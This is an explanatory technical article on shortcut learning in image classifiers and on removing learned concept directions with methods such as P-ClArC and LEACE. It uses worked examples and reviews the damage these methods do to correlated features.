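# Removing learned concept directions to suppress shortcuts in image classifiers, and the damage to correlated features

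## Shortcuts in image classifiers and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as horse or cow, benign or malignant. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and sometimes learn to rely on the wrong features. A network trained to judge skin lesions may detect sticking plasters instead, because plasters appeared only beside harmless lesions in its training photographs. Concept removal is a way to repair such a network after training. An engineer finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that represents plasters and deletes it, often without retraining. A known drawback is that the deletion also tends to damage other features that lie partly along the same direction, including some the network needs.

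### How a correlation becomes a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels of the training images, so the network can learn to use any feature that helps predict those labels. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. For example, if most cows in the training set stand on grass, a network that detects grass does well on those images but fails on an image of a cow on a beach. The task feature is the one the classifier should use, which in this example is the animal itself.

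*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A small network learned to classify new images with the same layout very well, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller), and nothing in the images shows that shape is the intended one. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the shortcut, because researchers usually make it by setting aside a random part of the same collection, so it has the same correlations as the training set.

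PASCAL VOC, a collection of Flickr photographs used in a well-known recognition competition, contains a real example of a shortcut. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described a classifier that used this watermark to recognise horses and failed without it. Organisers and competitors had overlooked the watermark for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The shortcut was easy to miss because a classifier that relies on watermarks scores well on test photographs that have them. This behaviour is nicknamed "Clever Hans" after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was really watching the questioner's face, as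 *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

The plasters appear in images from the ISIC archive, which pools photographs of skin lesions from many independent groups. One group studied moles in children and stuck large colourful plasters next to benign lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used these images in *Interpretations are useful* for what is now a standard test case. Their version of the data has 2,284 malignant and 19,370 benign images. Plasters appear in 9,209 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so the rule "plaster means benign" is never wrong in this dataset. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a network trained on these images classified benign lesions more or less at random once the plasters were removed. It would be more worrying if a network classified a melanoma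 as benign because there was a plaster beside it.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, the network could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

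### Why networks prefer simple cues

A feature that correlates with the label can become a shortcut, but whether a network relies on it depends heavily on how easy the feature is to learn. Researchers call the tendency to rely on easily learned features simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested shortcut reliance with images made by joining two pictures. One half showed a handwritten zero or one, and the other half showed a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard network designs used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicle halves among the test images barely changed the outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance. The vehicle half was also learnable, since a network trained on it alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

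A network can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts better. In a second experiment, on synthetic data, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%.

The all-or-nothing result is probably due partly to the datasets being artificial. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features keep some predictive power when the simple ones work only for certain subgroups, and it cites earlier evidence that retraining just the last layer of a network can make it use the task feature again. This matters for concept removal because a network that has learned only the shortcut has no other feature to classify with once the shortcut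 is deleted.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will switch from one feature to the other. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a candidate rule *p* is

cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training images, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per image that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small *L* and a larger *D*. The task feature has it the other way round, at least in the classic case. Setting the two costs equal gives the dataset size at which the task feature becomes the cheaper choice:

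*N*\* = (*L*<sub>task</sub> − *L*<sub>shortcut</sub>) / (*D*<sub>shortcut</sub> − *D*<sub>task</sub>)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per image. With fewer than 50,000 images, the shortcut gives the shorter total description. If the shortcut becomes less reliable, *D*<sub>shortcut</sub> rises and the switch to the task feature happens at a smaller number of images.

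Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of trained networks. The digits are very different from hospital scans, and the theory assumes that features don't mix. The experiments also showed that more data can increase reliance on a shortcut. When the images carried watermarks that predicted the label well but took a lot of memorising, networks used the digit's shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks as the data grew.

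### Accuracy by group

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect reliance on a shortcut. Researchers usually divide the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the shortcut is present, and measure accuracy on each group separately. This table uses invented numbers for a lesion classifier that relies almost entirely on plasters.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
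| Benign, plaster | 475 | 474 | 99.8% |
| Malignant, no plaster | 475 | 474 | 99.8% |
| Benign, no plaster | 25 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Malignant, plaster | 25 | 1 | 4.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The classifier is 95% accurate overall but misses 24 of 25 melanomas that have a plaster next to them. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, (99.8 + 99.8 + 4.0 + 4.0) / 4 = 51.9%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 4.0%.

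A trained network can have high overall accuracy and still fail on some groups of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained classifiers on small datasets in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer from two hospitals. Images from one hospital are pinker and images from the other more purple because the hospitals use different equipment. The network's overall accuracy was 99.0% on the validation images, which are used to choose between models. On the same images, its average group accuracy was 75.0% and its worst group accuracy was 0.0%. On a large test set with equal groups, the average was 55.3% and the worst was 9.2%.

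The validation figures show how fragile group accuracies can be. The 200 validation images included only two from each rare group, so each of those groups could only score 0, 50 or 100%. The overall accuracy of 99.0% means there were two errors, and both must have been in the same rare group. The training images were no use as a check either, because the network classified every group with 100% accuracy, having presumably memorised the few exceptions.

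The same experiments fit simplicity bias reasonably well. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 1.8% when the shortcut was background brightness and 7.3% when it was watermark opacity. It was 38.2% when the task was to classify hair colour and the shortcut was the person's gender, which a network has to detect by combining many smaller cues. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the simplicity of the shortcut may not explain all of the gap.

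### What a correction acts on

A neural network computes its answer in a series of steps, or layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Pick one layer, usually a late one. The list of numbers that it produces for an image *x* is the activation *a*(*x*), and the rest of the network, which turns activations into class scores, is the head. The whole classifier is then

*f*(*x*) = head(*a*(*x*))

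An activation with several hundred numbers is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions. If images with plasters tend to lie to one side of otherwise similar images without them, the vector *v* that points towards that side is the concept direction for plasters, also called a concept activation vector (CAV). When *v* is scaled to length one, the dot product *v* · *a*(*x*) measures how far the image lies along it. Removing the concept means making this dot product the same for every image, so that the head can no longer use it to tell images apart.

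### Attacked and clean test sets

Removing a learned concept direction can leave the classifier as dependent on the shortcut as before, or it can damage other features, so the two failures need separate tests.

To measure a classifier's remaining reliance on a shortcut, researchers insert the shortcut into every test image, creating an attacked test set, and count how many correct predictions become wrong. In the skin lesion data, this is the only way to test how a classifier handles melanomas with patches, since the archive version described above contains none. For the experiments in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), researchers took patches from benign photographs and blended them into pictures of melanomas, sampling five patch images for each melanoma.

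In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured reliance on bright light reflections, which are correlated with one of the benign diagnoses in the ISIC2019 lesion data. They compared accuracy on clean images with accuracy when every image had a reflection pasted on. Without correction, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 20.1% for VGG16, from 83.3% to 50.1% for ResNet18, and from 85.3% to 57.9% for EfficientNet-B0. Some of such a drop may be unrelated to the shortcut, because a pasted object can cover part of the task feature. Bareeva and colleagues noticed this when a green box in their synthetic bird pictures hid the beak.

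To measure collateral damage, researchers compare the classifier's accuracy before and after the correction on a clean test set (images without the shortcut).

Measuring accuracy only on images with the shortcut can hide a loss of accuracy on clean images. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training pictures of one bird, class 0, and switched the labels of those pictures to class 1. The resulting ResNet18 correctly classified 98.8% of clean images but only 12.1% of images with the box. They then applied P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation), which sets each activation's component along the shortcut direction to its average value on images without the shortcut. Accuracy rose to 100% on images with the box but fell to 40.1% on clean images.

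The figures are consistent with a network that predicts "class 0" for every image. The box images all come from class 0, so that prediction is always right for them. If a third of class 0 has the box, class 0 makes up about 40% of the remaining clean images, which matches the clean accuracy. An attacked test set with birds from both classes would have revealed this.

Clean accuracy alone is no better, since a correction that does nothing leaves it at 98.8%. It can also miss damage to task features. A network that associates patches with benign lesions may associate their absence with cancer, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes this loss of accuracy on benign images without patches. Removing the patch direction from such a network could improve accuracy on those images while harming a task feature. If the two effects cancel, clean accuracy stays the same.

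### Damage to the task and damage to other concepts

"Collateral damage" can mean a loss of accuracy on the classifier's own task, or a loss of information about other concepts in the same layer, whether or not the task needs them.

Bareeva and colleagues use the example of a horse classifier that relies on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles are striped, so removing the hurdle direction can also weaken the network's ability to detect stripes. This lowers accuracy if the classifier has to distinguish horses from zebras. Accuracy might not change if the task only involves horses and cows, and the damage would then appear only when someone reused the layer for a task that includes zebras.

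Conversely, a head trained only on unaltered activations may classify altered ones poorly, so that accuracy falls even though the layer still holds most of the information. Retraining the head could then recover much of the accuracy, but it could not restore information that the removal had erased from the layer.

Most studies of concept removal measure only the first loss. Delzer and Bender, for example, compare five correction methods by their group accuracies. Bareeva and colleagues also show that clean lesion images with pale skin or white patches score high along the reflection direction, so the direction carries more than reflections. They measure this overlap before the removal, but afterward they report only accuracy, F1 (a related score), and how much of the network's attention falls on the shortcut. To measure the second loss directly, one could train a simple detector for another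 concept, such as pale skin, on the layer's activations before the removal, train another on the activations after it, and compare how well the two detect the concept.

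## How a concept direction is learned from labelled images

To find a concept direction, a researcher needs a trained classifier and two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. The researcher chooses a layer, runs both sets through the network without changing its weights, records each image's activation at that layer, and computes a vector that points from the activations without the concept towards those with it.

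Learning a concept direction also requires labels for which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender twice ran each correction method that needs these labels, once with the true labels and once with labels from a program that groups images by which regions influenced the network's decision.

### From images to activations

The best layer depends on the concept, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating Neural Space*. Networks tend to represent simple properties such as colours and edges in early layers, and more abstract concepts such as plasters nearer the output. Studies of shortcuts mostly use late layers. For example, Bareeva and colleagues worked just after the last convolutional layer of each network. A direction is valid only for the layer it came from, because the numbers in other layers represent different things.

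A convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each position on a coarse grid over the image. In ResNet18, the last such layer has a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers, one per channel, at each position. Researchers can pool these into one activation per image by taking each channel's average or maximum over the 49 positions. Without pooling, the direction would have 25,088 entries and would tie the concept to particular places in the image.

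Averaging also weakens the signal from small objects. If a plaster covers five of the 49 positions and raises a channel by 1 at each, the channel's average rises by only about 0.1, while the other 44 positions still add variation. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but keeps only each channel's strongest response.

### The filter CAV

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept. Researchers usually compute a CAV by training a small linear classifier to detect the concept from the network's activations. The classifier multiplies each activation value by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "concept present" if the total is above a threshold. The list of weights is the filter CAV.

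Let *A* be a table with one row per image that holds the image's activation, and let *c* be the list of concept labels, 1 for images with the concept and 0 for images without it. Ridge regression, one of several linear methods in use, chooses the weights *h* and an offset *b* that minimise

‖*c* − *Ah* − *b*‖² + λ‖*h*‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the labels. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. The most common choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the gap between the two groups of activations. Both methods fit *h* to separate the groups, and neither requires *h* to match the change that the concept causes in the activations.

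### The pattern CAV

Pahde and colleagues turned the regression around. Their pattern CAV predicts the activations from the label, using a method that Haufe and colleagues had proposed in 2014 for brain imaging. The solution is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label:

*h*<sub>pattern</sub> = cov(*a*, *c*) / var(*c*)

For a yes/no label, this is the difference between the mean activation of images with the concept, *m*<sub>1</sub>, and the mean activation of images without it, *m*<sub>0</sub>. If a fraction *p* of the images have the concept, the overall mean is *p m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *m*<sub>0</sub>.

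- Images with the concept lie on average (1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) from the overall mean, and their label lies 1 − *p* above the mean label.
- Images without the concept lie on average −*p*(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) from the overall mean, and their label lies *p* below the mean label.

Multiplying the two deviations in each group and weighting the groups by their size gives the covariance:

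cov(*a*, *c*) = *p*(1 − *p*)²(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *p*)*p*²(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>)

The variance of a yes/no label is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing leaves

*h*<sub>pattern</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>

The difference of means has no λ to tune, and random labelling mistakes do it little harm. If a fraction *q* of the images labelled "with plaster" are really random images without one, the difference becomes (1 − *q*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>), which is shorter but points the same way.

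### Why a filter can point away from the concept

A linear classifier can use any signal that helps it separate the groups, including signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose one channel responds to plasters and lamp brightness, while a second responds only to lamp brightness. Adding a plaster changes only the first channel, so the true direction is (1, 0). But lamp brightness varies between photographs, which adds noise to the first channel. A good detector therefore subtracts the second channel from the first to cancel the lamp's effect, giving the second channel a negative weight even though plasters have no effect on it.

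Pahde and colleagues prove this for a two-channel model. In an invented example, a plaster raises the first channel by 1, the lamp adds the same variation to both channels, with a variance of 0.5, and each channel has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The best weights are then (1, −0.83), about 40° from the true direction, (1, 0). Both sets of weights give an average gap of 1 between the groups, but the best weights reduce the standard deviation within each group from 0.77 to 0.43, so the detector makes fewer mistakes. The difference of means is still (1, 0), because the lamp is equally bright on average in both groups.

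Filters also depend on the scale of each channel. Suppose a plaster raises two channels equally and the filter weights them equally. If the first channel's values were ten times larger in every image, adding a plaster would move the activation along (10, 1), and the pattern CAV would point in that direction. A logistic regression without a penalty could make the same predictions as before with its first weight divided by ten, so its direction would become (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) is 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

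For a least-squares filter without a penalty, the two directions are related exactly:

*h*<sub>pattern</sub> = Σ *h*<sub>filter</sub> / var(*c*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. They point the same way if the variation within each group is equally large in every direction, which is unlikely in a real network.

### Measuring alignment in real networks

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

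- **ISIC2019:** 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanomas.
- **Pediatric Bone Age:** 12,611 X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, with the brightness raised in 20% of the images from one group.
- **FunnyBirds:** 5,000 training pictures of computer-generated birds in ten classes. One part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defines each class, and the other parts are random.

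Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they could observe how the concept changes the activation of each image *x*<sub>*i*</sub>:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> with concept) − *a*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> without concept)

The alignment of a direction *h* is the average cosine similarity between *h* and these changes.

The pattern CAV had better alignment than the filter CAV at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The filter CAV was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, so it remains the better choice for detecting a concept. On the bird pictures, most of the filter classifiers recognised the concept in new images with over 90% accuracy, so poor training doesn't explain the filter CAV's poor alignment.

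Several further tests fit this explanation. Rescaling the channels to a common range improved the filter's alignment, but not enough to match the pattern CAV. In three networks, the filter's error was larger in channels with higher variance, while the pattern's error was not. When Pahde and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some images, the filter's alignment fell quickly and the pattern's hardly changed.

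They also plotted where in the bird pictures a small step along each direction would change the class score. In VGG16, the pattern CAV picked out the part that defined the class. The filter CAV gave a noisy map, and for some wing pictures the noise outweighed the signal, so the wing appeared to count against its own class. That can't be right, because the wing was the only valid feature for recognising those birds. In ResNet18, every direction had a positive effect at all 49 positions, and the choice of direction did not affect the test result.

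A better direction should also improve the correction. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on how much the class score changes along the shortcut direction. For the VGG16 trained on lesions with timestamps, accuracy on the attacked test set was 28% before the correction, 36% after it with an SVM filter, and 69% after it with the pattern CAV. Clean accuracy in the same three cases was 82%, 81% and 80%. The gain was smaller in a vision transformer, where accuracy on the attacked test set rose from 67% to 73% with the pattern CAV and to 72% with the best filter. For real plasters, the kind of direction made little difference, partly because some of the networks barely relied on plasters before the correction.

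The pattern CAV doesn't always give the best results. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) report that a ResNet18 trained on the brightened X-rays reached 74% accuracy on the attacked test set with the best filter, but only 67% with the pattern CAV. They suspect that other relevant signals correlate with the shortcut's direction. In a ResNet18 trained on lesions with timestamps, the pattern CAV raised attacked accuracy from 54% to 73% but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the filters kept clean accuracy at 82% or more.

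### Features that co-occur with the shortcut

The lamp in the earlier example averaged out because it was unrelated to plasters, but a feature that is more common in images with plasters remains part of the learned direction, however many images the researcher collects.

Take a layer with only two dimensions. The first is the shortcut axis, with a value of 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not. The second, at a right angle to it, is the task axis, which works the same way for the task feature. An image with both features has the activation (1, 1), and the true shortcut direction is (1, 0). Now suppose that the task feature is present in 90% of the images with the shortcut and in 15% of those without it. The means and their difference are

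*m*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0.9)

*m*<sub>0</sub> = (0, 0.15)

*h*<sub>pattern</sub> = (1, 0.75)

This vector has length √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so normalizing it gives (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the true direction is 0.8, an angle of about 37°. The second entry comes entirely from the difference between 90% and 15%. Removing this direction also removes part of the task feature.

A filter CAV does better here. The first coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, so a least-squares filter without a penalty gives exactly (1, 0). With independent noise of variance 0.1 on each axis and groups of equal size, the filter becomes (1, 0.36), because the task feature then helps predict whether the shortcut is present. The pattern CAV stays at (1, 0.75). The pattern CAV is less sensitive to unrelated variation, but in this example it includes more of a feature that co-occurs with the shortcut.

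### Sampling within one class

Taking both sets of images from the same class reduces the problem. If the class depends only on the task feature, every image in it has that feature, so the means become (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their difference is (1, 0), the true direction.

This only works if the class contains images both with and without the shortcut. In the ISIC archive data, only the benign class qualifies, because no malignant image has a plaster.

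A direction learned within one class still picks up other features that co-occur with the shortcut in that class. Since the plasters came from a study of children, benign lesions with plasters also tend to be on young skin. If we add a third axis for young skin, and young skin is present in 60% of benign images with plasters and 20% of those without, the direction found within the benign class is (1, 0, 0.4).

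The learned direction can also include some of the task feature if that feature's strength varies within the class. If children's moles look more clearly benign than adults', averaging 1.0 on the task axis against 0.8, the same percentages give an average of 0.92 for images with plasters and 0.84 for those without. The difference of means on the first two axes is then (1, 0.08).

### Paired images

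If a researcher can add the shortcut to an image without changing anything else, co-occurrence doesn't affect the learned direction. The original and edited images show the same skin and the same lesion, so these cancel when one image's activation is subtracted from the other's. In the two-dimensional example, every such pair gives (1, 0), whatever the percentages are.

Bareeva and colleagues rendered bird scenes with and without a green box. They also pasted cut-out plasters, reflections and pen marks onto clean lesion photographs, using 1,000 photographs for each shortcut. A hospital's colour cast would be fairly easy to imitate in the same way, but it is much harder to change a person's gender in a photograph without changing anything else.

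Pasted objects cause the same problem here as in attacked test sets. Where the green box hides a bird's beak, the two images in the pair also differ in whether the beak is visible. Bareeva and colleagues expected a large number of pairs to reduce this error. Averaging dilutes the error but can't cancel it, because the box sometimes hides a beak but never adds one. If every image had the task feature and the pasted object hid it in 20% of them, the learned direction in the two-dimensional example would be (1, −0.2).

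They then compared directions from paired images with directions from ordinary dataset images, using the same alignment measure as Pahde and colleagues. The table shows their results for two of the three networks.

| Network and shortcut | Pattern, pairs | Filter, pairs | Pattern, dataset | Filter, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
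| ResNet18, plaster | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| ResNet18, skin marker | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.089 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin marker | 0.440 | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

For the green box in ResNet18, a cosine of 0.824 corresponds to an angle of about 35°, and 0.101 to about 84°. With VGG16 included, the pattern CAV did better in all 12 comparisons on paired images and in nine of the 12 on dataset images. The three exceptions were all in EfficientNet-B0, and in two of them both directions were nearly useless.

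The pattern CAV's alignment was lower with dataset images than with the pairs in every case, and for plasters in EfficientNet-B0 it fell from 0.454 to slightly below zero. Co-occurring features are a likely cause, because the lesion photographs with plasters also differ from the rest in their diagnoses. But the comparison favours the pairs, because the measured change in activations comes from pasted plasters, and a real plaster may affect the network somewhat differently.

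The paired results are also somewhat circular. With paired images, the difference of means is the average of the individual changes *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the test compares an average with the kind of changes that went into it. Its score mostly measures how similar the changes are across images, and if the changes have similar lengths, no other fixed direction can score much higher. The score of 0.406 for plasters in ResNet18, an angle of about 66°, therefore suggests that a plaster moves images in quite different directions, and that even a carefully estimated single vector captures only part of the concept.

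## How the direction is removed from a trained classifier

P-ClArC removes a concept direction by adding a step between the chosen layer and the head, without changing the network's weights. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced both P-ClArC and a variant that needs further training.

### P-ClArC step by step

P-ClArC needs two vectors: the concept direction *v*, scaled to length one, and a reference point *z*, which is the mean activation of images without the shortcut. The corrected activation is

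*h*(*a*) = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

where *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) is the dot product of *v* and *a* − *z*. Suppose an image has the activation *a* = (2, 1), with *z* = (0.5, 0.5) and *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

1. Subtract the reference point: *a* − *z* = (1.5, 0.5).
2. Take the dot product with *v*: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. The image lies 1.5 further along *v* than the average clean image.
3. Multiply *v* by this number: 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 0.9).
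4. Subtract the result from the activation: (2, 1) − (1.2, 0.9) = (0.8, 0.1).

The image's component along *v* has dropped from 2.2 to 0.7, the same as *z*'s component along *v*. Every other image also ends up at 0.7. The image's component along (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to *v*, stays at −0.4.

The reference point keeps the corrected activations in the range the head was trained on. Without it, the projection would set the component along *v* to zero, turning (2, 1) into (0.24, −0.32). Clean images average 0.7 along *v*.

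Other reference points are possible. In a toy example with two classes, Anders and colleagues put the shortcut into class A only and used the mean of the clean class A images as *z*. This left the outputs for clean images unchanged, but the boundary between the classes lay closer to class A than to class B. Using the mean of all class A images, with and without the shortcut, would move the boundary towards the middle but would also change the outputs for clean images.

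Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Some ImageNet pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, show the garment on a mannequin, and the network had learned to associate mannequin heads with stoles. When the researchers shifted the activations of other images along the mannequin direction at an intermediate layer, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. This test is easy to pass because the projection deletes whatever the test adds along *v*, so they also used heatmaps to check that the network relied less on the mannequins in real photographs.

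### Several shortcuts at once

An engineer may want to remove plasters, reflections and pen marks together. If *V* is a table whose columns are the directions of all the shortcuts, the formula that Bareeva and colleagues give is

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

where *z* is now the mean activation of images without any of these shortcuts. The middle term, (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹, corrects for overlap between the directions. Take *v*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0, 0), *v*<sub>2</sub> = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an image with *a* − *z* = (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the component along each direction separately would leave (−0.64, −0.48, 1), which overshoots because the two directions share a part and the engineer has subtracted it twice. The formula leaves (0, 0, 1).

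### The two assumptions

P-ClArC assumes that inserting the shortcut into an image moves its activation along *v*. It also assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*, so clean images don't vary along it. If both assumptions hold, the correction removes the shortcut and leaves clean images unchanged. For example, a clean image at (0.2, 0.9) already has a component of 0.7 along *v* and doesn't move.

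The first assumption holds only partly for real shortcuts. For plasters in ResNet18, the best cosine similarity Bareeva and colleagues measured was 0.406. If a plaster changes an activation at that angle to *v*, the projection leaves √(1 − 0.406²) ≈ 91% of the change's length, and the head may still respond to what remains.

Anders and colleagues call the second assumption strong, and Bareeva and colleagues write that real networks rarely meet it. When a network doesn't meet it, the projection also removes part of other concepts.

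### A-ClArC: adding the shortcut everywhere

Anders and colleagues also proposed the opposite correction, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the shortcut to images of every class and continues training the network. Once the shortcut is equally common in all classes, it no longer helps predict the label, and the network can learn not to use it.

In activation space, A-ClArC uses the same formula as P-ClArC, but its reference point is the mean activation of images that have the shortcut. If that mean is (1.3, 1.1), its component along *v* is 1.7, and the clean image at (0.2, 0.9) moves to (1.0, 1.5). Only the layers after the chosen one change during this training, because changing the earlier layers would make *v* invalid.

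The formula adds the shortcut to every image, but in their experiments Anders and colleagues added it to a random share of images. In one test, they trained networks on handwritten digits, with a fifth of the images of one digit coloured. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on similar test images, but some fell to 10% when every test image had the colour. After further training with a fifth of the images in every class coloured, all the networks came close to 99% on the test set in which every image was coloured.

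To test A-ClArC on a VGG16 and 100 ImageNet classes, researchers added the direction to activations half of the time during ten rounds of training. A second network had the same extra training without the direction. Both networks were equally accurate on ordinary images, but the A-ClArC network did much better for all four shortcuts when the researchers added the direction to every test image. This shows only that the network is less affected by the vector, which may not match the shortcut. For a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, heatmaps showed that the network still relied on part of the pattern.

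### Making a concept unpredictable

P-ClArC guarantees that images don't differ along *v*, but the shortcut may also be detectable along other directions. Researchers working on language models developed methods with a broader aim called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the corrected activations.

Removing a filter CAV usually doesn't stop a new classifier from using the shortcut. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the means of the images with and without the shortcut differed by (1, 0.75), and the filter with noisy activations was (1, 0.36). Projecting out the filter leaves a difference of (−0.12, 0.35), which is 29% as long as the original and which a new classifier can still use.

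Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Null It Out* with Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out its weight vector, and repeats both steps on the result until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common label. Each round makes one classifier useless, and the failure to train another is the evidence that no other linear classifier works.

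For a yes/no concept, each round also removes one dimension. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would leave nothing, removing the task feature along with the shortcut. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word representations and 300 to remove it from the representations of the language model BERT.

A single projection can be enough if it uses the right direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can predict the concept no better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness, exactly when the groups with and without the concept have the same mean activation. With equal means, any linear score has the same average in both groups. If the loss function is convex, as the usual training losses are, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss.

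The pattern CAV is the difference between the two means, so P-ClArC with a pattern CAV makes the means equal on the images used to compute it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single projection of this kind with 35 rounds of INLP on word representations. The single projection gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP did better on a test of gender associations.

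The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, also makes the means equal, and among all linear corrections with an offset, it changes the activations least on average. It rescales the activation space so that the data vary equally in every direction, projects out the concept there, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, if the covariance matrix of the activations has an inverse, this simplifies to

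*h*(*a*) = *a* − *u* · *w*ᵀ(*a* − *μ*) / *w*ᵀ*u*

where *u* is the pattern CAV, *w* is the least-squares filter CAV without a penalty, and *μ* is the mean activation of all images. LEACE uses the filter to measure how strongly an image shows the concept, and the pattern to subtract it.

The plaster and lamp example shows the benefit of LEACE over an ordinary projection. The first channel responded to plasters and lamp brightness, the second only to the lamp, and the two directions were *u* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, −0.83). Suppose that half the images have plasters and the average lamp level is zero, so that *μ* = (0.5, 0). Under a lamp 0.6 brighter than average, an image with a plaster has the activation (1.6, 0.6) and one without has (0.6, 0.6). LEACE turns both into (1.0, 0.6), which removes the plaster's effect and keeps most of the lamp's effect on the first channel. An ordinary projection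 to the same mean turns both into (0.5, 0.6), which removes the lamp's effect on that channel too. Over all images, LEACE's mean squared change to the activations is 0.43, about half the projection's 0.85.

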